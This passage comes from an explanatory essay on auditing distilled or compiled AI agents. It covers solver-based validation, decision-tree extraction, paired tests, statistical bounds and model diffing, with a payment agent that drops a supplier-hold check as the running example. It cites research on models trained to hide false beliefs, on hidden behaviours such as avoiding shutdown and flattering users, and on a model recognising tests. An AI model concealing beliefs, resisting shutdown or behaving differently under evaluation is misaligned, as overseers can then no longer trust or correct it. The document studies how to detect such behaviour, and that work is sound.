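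The validator turns the source and the output into logical formulas, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the two give different results. If the solver proves that none exists, the output is correct for every input the formulas cover. If it finds one, the developer can run that input and see the error.

The payment agent's rules are simple enough to check by hand. Let m mean that the invoice matches an order, and h that the supplier is on hold:

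reviewed procedure: pay if m and not h

compiled rule: pay if m

The two differ only when m and h are both true, so the solver would return a matching invoice from a supplier on hold. It would find this case even if the company had never had a supplier on hold.

Translation validation can handle large programs. In 2000, Necula built a validator for the GNU C compiler that compared a program before and after each stage of compilation. It could check many of the compiler's optimisations on programs as large as the Linux kernel. Alive2, a 2021 validator for the LLVM compiler, found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's own tests. Alive2 follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss errors that appear in later ones.

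The method requires both versions to have a precise meaning. A production rule has one, and so does the order of steps in a compiled workflow. But nobody can write a formula for "refer the invoice if the supplier seems suspicious", so a validator can't check a language model's judgement within a step. The formulas also have to represent the facts correctly. If they treat a cached "no hold" as equivalent to today's hold list, the validator will approve an out-of-date cache.

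### Extracting a policy small enough to verify

A neural network has no source code to check it against. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama described VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network and then verifies the tree. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle.

VIPER builds on DAgger, with the tree as the student and the network as the teacher, but it gives some situations more weight than others:

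weight = value of the best action − value of the worst action

For an ordinary invoice, suppose paying is worth 1 and referring it to a manager is worth 0.9, so the weight is 0.1. For a supplier on hold, suppose referring is worth 1 and paying is worth −10, so the weight is 11. One held supplier then counts as much as 110 ordinary invoices. This is a good way to protect a rare check, but only if a held supplier appears in training and the network's own estimates of these values are right.

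The researchers extracted three trees, each of which performed as well as the network it came from. They proved that the first never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that the second keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, a task with only four numbers to track. The third played a version of Atari Pong that supplied the positions of objects instead of an image, and they proved that small changes to its input wouldn't change its action.

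These systems are tiny compared with a language model that reads invoices and emails. The proof also covers only the tree, so it doesn't apply if a company verifies the tree and then deploys the network. But a payment tree would be much easier to review than the network, because anyone could see whether it checks for holds.

### Running both forms on the same case

For most modern agents, the practical method is to run the compiled form and the original reasoning on the same case and compare them. This applies the Soar manual's standard of correctness directly:

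1. Copy the situation into a test environment, so that neither run can make a real payment or affect the other.
2. Run the agent with the compiled form.
3. Disable the compiled form, turn off learning so the agent can't recreate it, and run the agent again.
4. Compare the actions, and have somebody examine each disagreement.

To compare an agent's behaviour with and without something it learned, a tester can remove the chunk in Soar or hide the skill from an agent that saves skills. Mao and colleagues used this comparison to find patterns for their benchmark. They let an agent complete a malicious task and write a skill from it, then ran a related harmless task with and without that skill. They kept a pattern only if the harmless task was safe by itself and the skill either contained an unsafe procedure or made the task harmful.

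A distilled network can't switch back to its teacher's reasoning, so the company can compare the two only if it has kept the teacher. When their answers differ, somebody also has to judge which is right, since the student may be better at the task.

Suppose the two forms agree on all of n cases. If the true rate of disagreement is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreements is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate:

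p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The last column below applies the bound to a company that pays 50,000 invoices a year.

| Cases with no disagreement | 95% upper bound | Disagreements this would allow in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
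| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1 or 2 |

A test of 1,000 cases that finds no disagreements is consistent with up to 150 disagreements a year. If the test finds one disagreement, the upper bound on the disagreement rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases tested. With two, it rises to about 6.3 ÷ n.

Invoices are often not fully independent. If the 1,000 invoices come from ten suppliers, and each supplier's hold status stays the same throughout, the test covers only ten cases of the hold check. With n = 10, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% of suppliers.

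The bound also applies only to cases like the ones in the sample. The payment agent's first 1,000 invoices gave a bound of 0.3%, but the compiled rule went wrong on 2% of the next 1,000 because the suppliers were different.

### Choosing cases that could reveal a difference

If one supplier in 1,000 is on hold, an auditor must sample 2,995 invoices at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one from a held supplier. An auditor who has read the procedure can instead create a held supplier in a test environment and find the missing check on the first try.

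| Test | Payment agent | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Change one condition | Put the supplier of a payable invoice on hold | The compiled form lacks the check |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Move the supplier to another city | The compiled form uses something the procedure ignores |
| Change a fact after compilation | Let the agent clear a supplier, then put it on hold | The compiled form is out of date |
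| Change the goal after compilation | Tell the agent to delay all payments until Friday | The compiled form still serves the old goal |

The last two tests work like the devaluation experiments on rats. An agent can pass one test and fail the other, just as an agent with a successor representation adapts to a new reward but not to a new layout.

If a procedure has ten conditions, the auditor needs only ten altered cases to change each one separately. These cases would miss a check that fails only when two conditions change together. Testing every pair adds 45 cases, and testing every combination would take 1,024.

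In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used pairs of this kind in medicine. A model organism is a model deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can study it or test ways of finding it. Wang and colleagues trained models with three biases, including one towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. For each bias, they built two sets of medical questions that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant feature. A model had acquired the bias as intended if it gave the biased answer often on one set and rarely on the other.

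An auditor who doesn't know which condition is missing can have a program search for inputs on which the two forms disagree. DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts with an ordinary input and gradually changes it until several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including road scenes where a self-driving car would have hit a guard rail. For the payment agent, a program could vary the supplier, amount, dates and hold status until the two forms chose different actions.

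A search can prove that a difference exists but can't show how common it is, because the program looks for unusual cases. The 3 ÷ n bound doesn't apply to its results either. If a search of 10,000 cases finds no difference, a better search might still find one.

### When the reasoning is random

Counting disagreements can mislead when an agent chooses at random. If a language model pays a borderline invoice on 90% of runs and refers it to a manager on the rest, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A distilled copy with the same probabilities would also disagree with the original 18% of the time, so the auditor first has to measure how often two runs of the original disagree.

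Comparing only the most common answers can hide a real change. Suppose the original pays an invoice with probability 0.6 and refers it to a manager with probability 0.4, while the compiled model pays with probability 0.99. Paying is the top choice for both, but the compiled model has almost stopped referring these invoices. Stanton and colleagues therefore measured both agreement and the difference between the full sets of probabilities, calculating the latter with the same formula as the loss in context distillation. The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 1.18 in this example.

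If the auditor can see only the agents' actions, each agent has to handle the same case many times. The uncertainty in the difference between two observed shares, a and b, after n runs of each agent is roughly:

standard error = √[(a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)) ÷ n]

If each agent runs 100 times and the shares are 90% and 80%, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is just about large enough to trust. To detect a fall from 98% to 97% with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 1,950 runs of each agent on that one case. An auditor who tests 1,000 cases with the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50 to look different by chance.

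Setting the temperature to zero makes most language models' outputs nearly repeatable, so comparisons need far fewer runs. But if the agent runs at a higher temperature in production, a test at zero measures different behaviour from what customers will see.

Long pieces of reasoning are harder to compare, because two runs rarely produce the same text. Wang and colleagues gave grade-school mathematics problems to an original model and its retrained version, and kept the problems that both got right. They then showed a judge model some labelled examples and had it guess which model wrote each remaining chain of thought. A judge that can't tell the two apart will be right about half the time, and with 100 guesses, anything between about 40% and 60% could be chance. This test can show that a model's reasoning has changed, but not whether the change matters, because a judge could score well just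 because one model writes shorter sentences.

### Comparing networks before and after training

All these tests detect a change only if somebody tries an input that reveals it. Model diffing instead compares what happens inside two networks, usually a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on new data). As a network reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. If training has changed how the model handles suppliers on hold, the change should appear somewhere in the activations, perhaps before anyone has seen it in the model's behaviour.

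A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single list of concepts to describe both models:

activations ≈ constant + sum over concepts of strength × pattern

The strength of each concept is the same for both models, but each model has its own pattern of activations for it. If a concept appears only after training, its pattern in the earlier model should shrink to nothing. A score measures this from the size of the two patterns:

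score = ½ × [1 + (later size − earlier size) ÷ larger size]

A concept with size 0 in the earlier model and 1 in the later one scores 1, so it looks new. One with sizes of 0.9 and 1 scores 0.55, which means the models share it. If distillation had erased the payment model's concept of a hold, that concept would score close to 0. A score near one half would be less informative, because the student might still represent holds but no longer use them when deciding whether to pay.

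The original crosscoder often marked concepts as new when the earlier model already used them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this to two problems in how the crosscoder learns. Its training penalises large patterns, which can shrink a concept's pattern to zero in the earlier model even though that model uses the concept. It can also describe the same concept differently for each model. They compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, and found that one or both problems affected most of the 3,176 concepts the crosscoder had marked as new. A version that keeps only the strongest concepts, without penalising size, largely fixed this. The new concepts it found included ones for false information and for several kinds of refusal.

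Teachers and students often have different architectures, so auditors also need to be able to compare such models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the concept list for each model to make concepts unique to one model easier to find. In an artificial test where they knew which concepts each model had, this version found more of the real differences but also raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

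The researchers found a concept in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled whether it followed the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects. Strengthening or weakening this concept changed the model's answers accordingly. They didn't compare a teacher with its own student, so it is still unknown how well the method would find a check lost in distillation.

Crosscoders also tend to miss narrow changes, because they learn the concepts that explain most of the activations, and a narrow change explains very little. A lost hold check might be such a change. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a training term that rewards the crosscoder for explaining the difference between the two models. They tested it on ten model organisms and found concepts that controlled the new behaviour, confirming this by strengthening and weakening the concepts. One of the ten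 was a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Two of its strongest new concepts responded to numbers, and one of these also responded to cats.

### Activation differences

A simpler method subtracts one model's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At a middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions. They then translated these differences into related words, and also added them back into the fine-tuned model as it generated text, to exaggerate whatever had changed.

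The related words included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, although the web text was unrelated to baking. They included "cat" and "kitty" for a student model that had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

The researchers gave these results to a language model acting as an auditor, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. A similar auditor with 50 prompts but no activation differences did so for 39%.

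### Whether the test cases are too easy

The 91% success rate probably overstates how well the method would work on a real product, because each model organism was trained on a narrow set of similar examples, which leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning* gives good evidence for this explanation. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the fine-tuned models generally got worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that they had learned to expect the training subject everywhere.

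Mixing one part of unrelated, ordinary text into ten parts of training data made the traces much weaker, and with equal parts the auditor's average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces. A company that distils its payment agent from a wide range of office tasks would probably see little in the activation differences, even if the student had lost the hold check.

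In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their activations. They run both models on the same text and, at each position, subtract the original model's logit for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. They list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, then count which tokens are listed most often across about 1,000 pieces of text. When the training data was mixed with unrelated text, this worked better than comparing activations at every ratio they tried, including two parts unrelated text to one part training data.

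They also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that these systems give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. This gives an auditor a useful start, but the token "chocolate" by itself isn't enough to work out what the model believes about chocolate.

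The choice of text still matters. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the models read Spanish or multilingual text, so an auditor of the payment agent should use invoices and supplier emails as well as random web pages. The method finds tokens that became more likely, but losing a check might make "hold" less likely, so the auditor should also run the subtraction in reverse.

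Model organisms can also make a detection method look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published organisms by a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The more an organism's abilities recovered, the more a tool for reading activations tended to improve at revealing its hidden rule. In another set of 19 organisms, the same kind of tool worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they suggest that published success rates depend partly on how researchers made the test models.

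*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to look for a hidden behaviour by training a small share of a model's weights towards it and watching how quickly it spreads. In all five cases, including flattering users and avoiding shutdown, a model that already had the behaviour in a few narrow situations picked it up more widely than a control model did. Training 3% to 10% of the weights usually produced the largest difference. This fits with Lee and colleagues' bilingual student, which relearned Korean quickly because it had never really lost it. To use this method, an auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour and have a comparable model without it.

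Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise, over the course of its training, that somebody was testing it. For a payment agent, model diffing would be most useful for suggesting what to test. If a diff suggests that the student handles holds differently, running 100 cases with held suppliers would give a much clearer answer.

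### Keeping compiled forms under review

Most of these methods need something that a company may have thrown away, such as the teacher, the original rules or an earlier version of a skill. The company should therefore keep every version of a compiled form, along with whatever produced it. For their benchmark, Mao and colleagues saved the whole skill library after each update, a list of the skills that had changed, and the skills the agent retrieved for each task. They could then see when an unsafe skill first appeared and which tasks had used it.

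The payment agent's log should record which rule, skill or model version led to each payment, and when the agent last read the hold list. If an auditor finds a bad rule, the company can find every payment that depended on it. With a neural network, the log can record the version but not which of its weights were responsible, so the company may have to recheck everything that version did.

A new review is needed when a compiled form is added or edited, an instruction or fact it depends on changes, a related skill is deleted, a new kind of supplier appears, or the agent moves to a different model. The agent can also keep testing itself by rerunning a random sample of its cases with the slow procedure. If it handles 10,000 invoices a month and rechecks 300, a month without disagreements puts an upper bound of about 1% on the disagreement rate, with 95% confidence. The company should add every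 unusual case to these checks, because a random sample will contain few of them.

The response to a failed check can be reversible. The version of SafeEvolve designed to protect usefulness starts by making the agent less likely to choose a suspect skill, then sets the skill aside reversibly, and finally retires it. This gradual approach makes sense when the evidence is weak. But developers should immediately disable a skill that might pay a fraudulent supplier, since restoring a good skill is much easier than recovering the money.

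Some decisions are better left uncompiled, and Soar lets a designer block learning in chosen substates or allow it only in chosen ones. Its manual describes this as a practical aid and not part of the theory. The designer of the payment agent could block learning where the agent decides whether to pay, and allow it in a deeper substate where the agent matches invoices to orders. The agent would then get faster at matching but would still look for a hold note before every payment.

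Developers can't cleanly block a neural network from learning one kind of decision. If they remove payment decisions from the training data, the student may still learn a payment habit from other examples. A safer design keeps the decision outside the network, in ordinary code that reads the current hold list and refuses any payment to a supplier on it. The lookup adds a little time to each invoice, but the delay is worthwhile when the company may not be able to reverse the payment.
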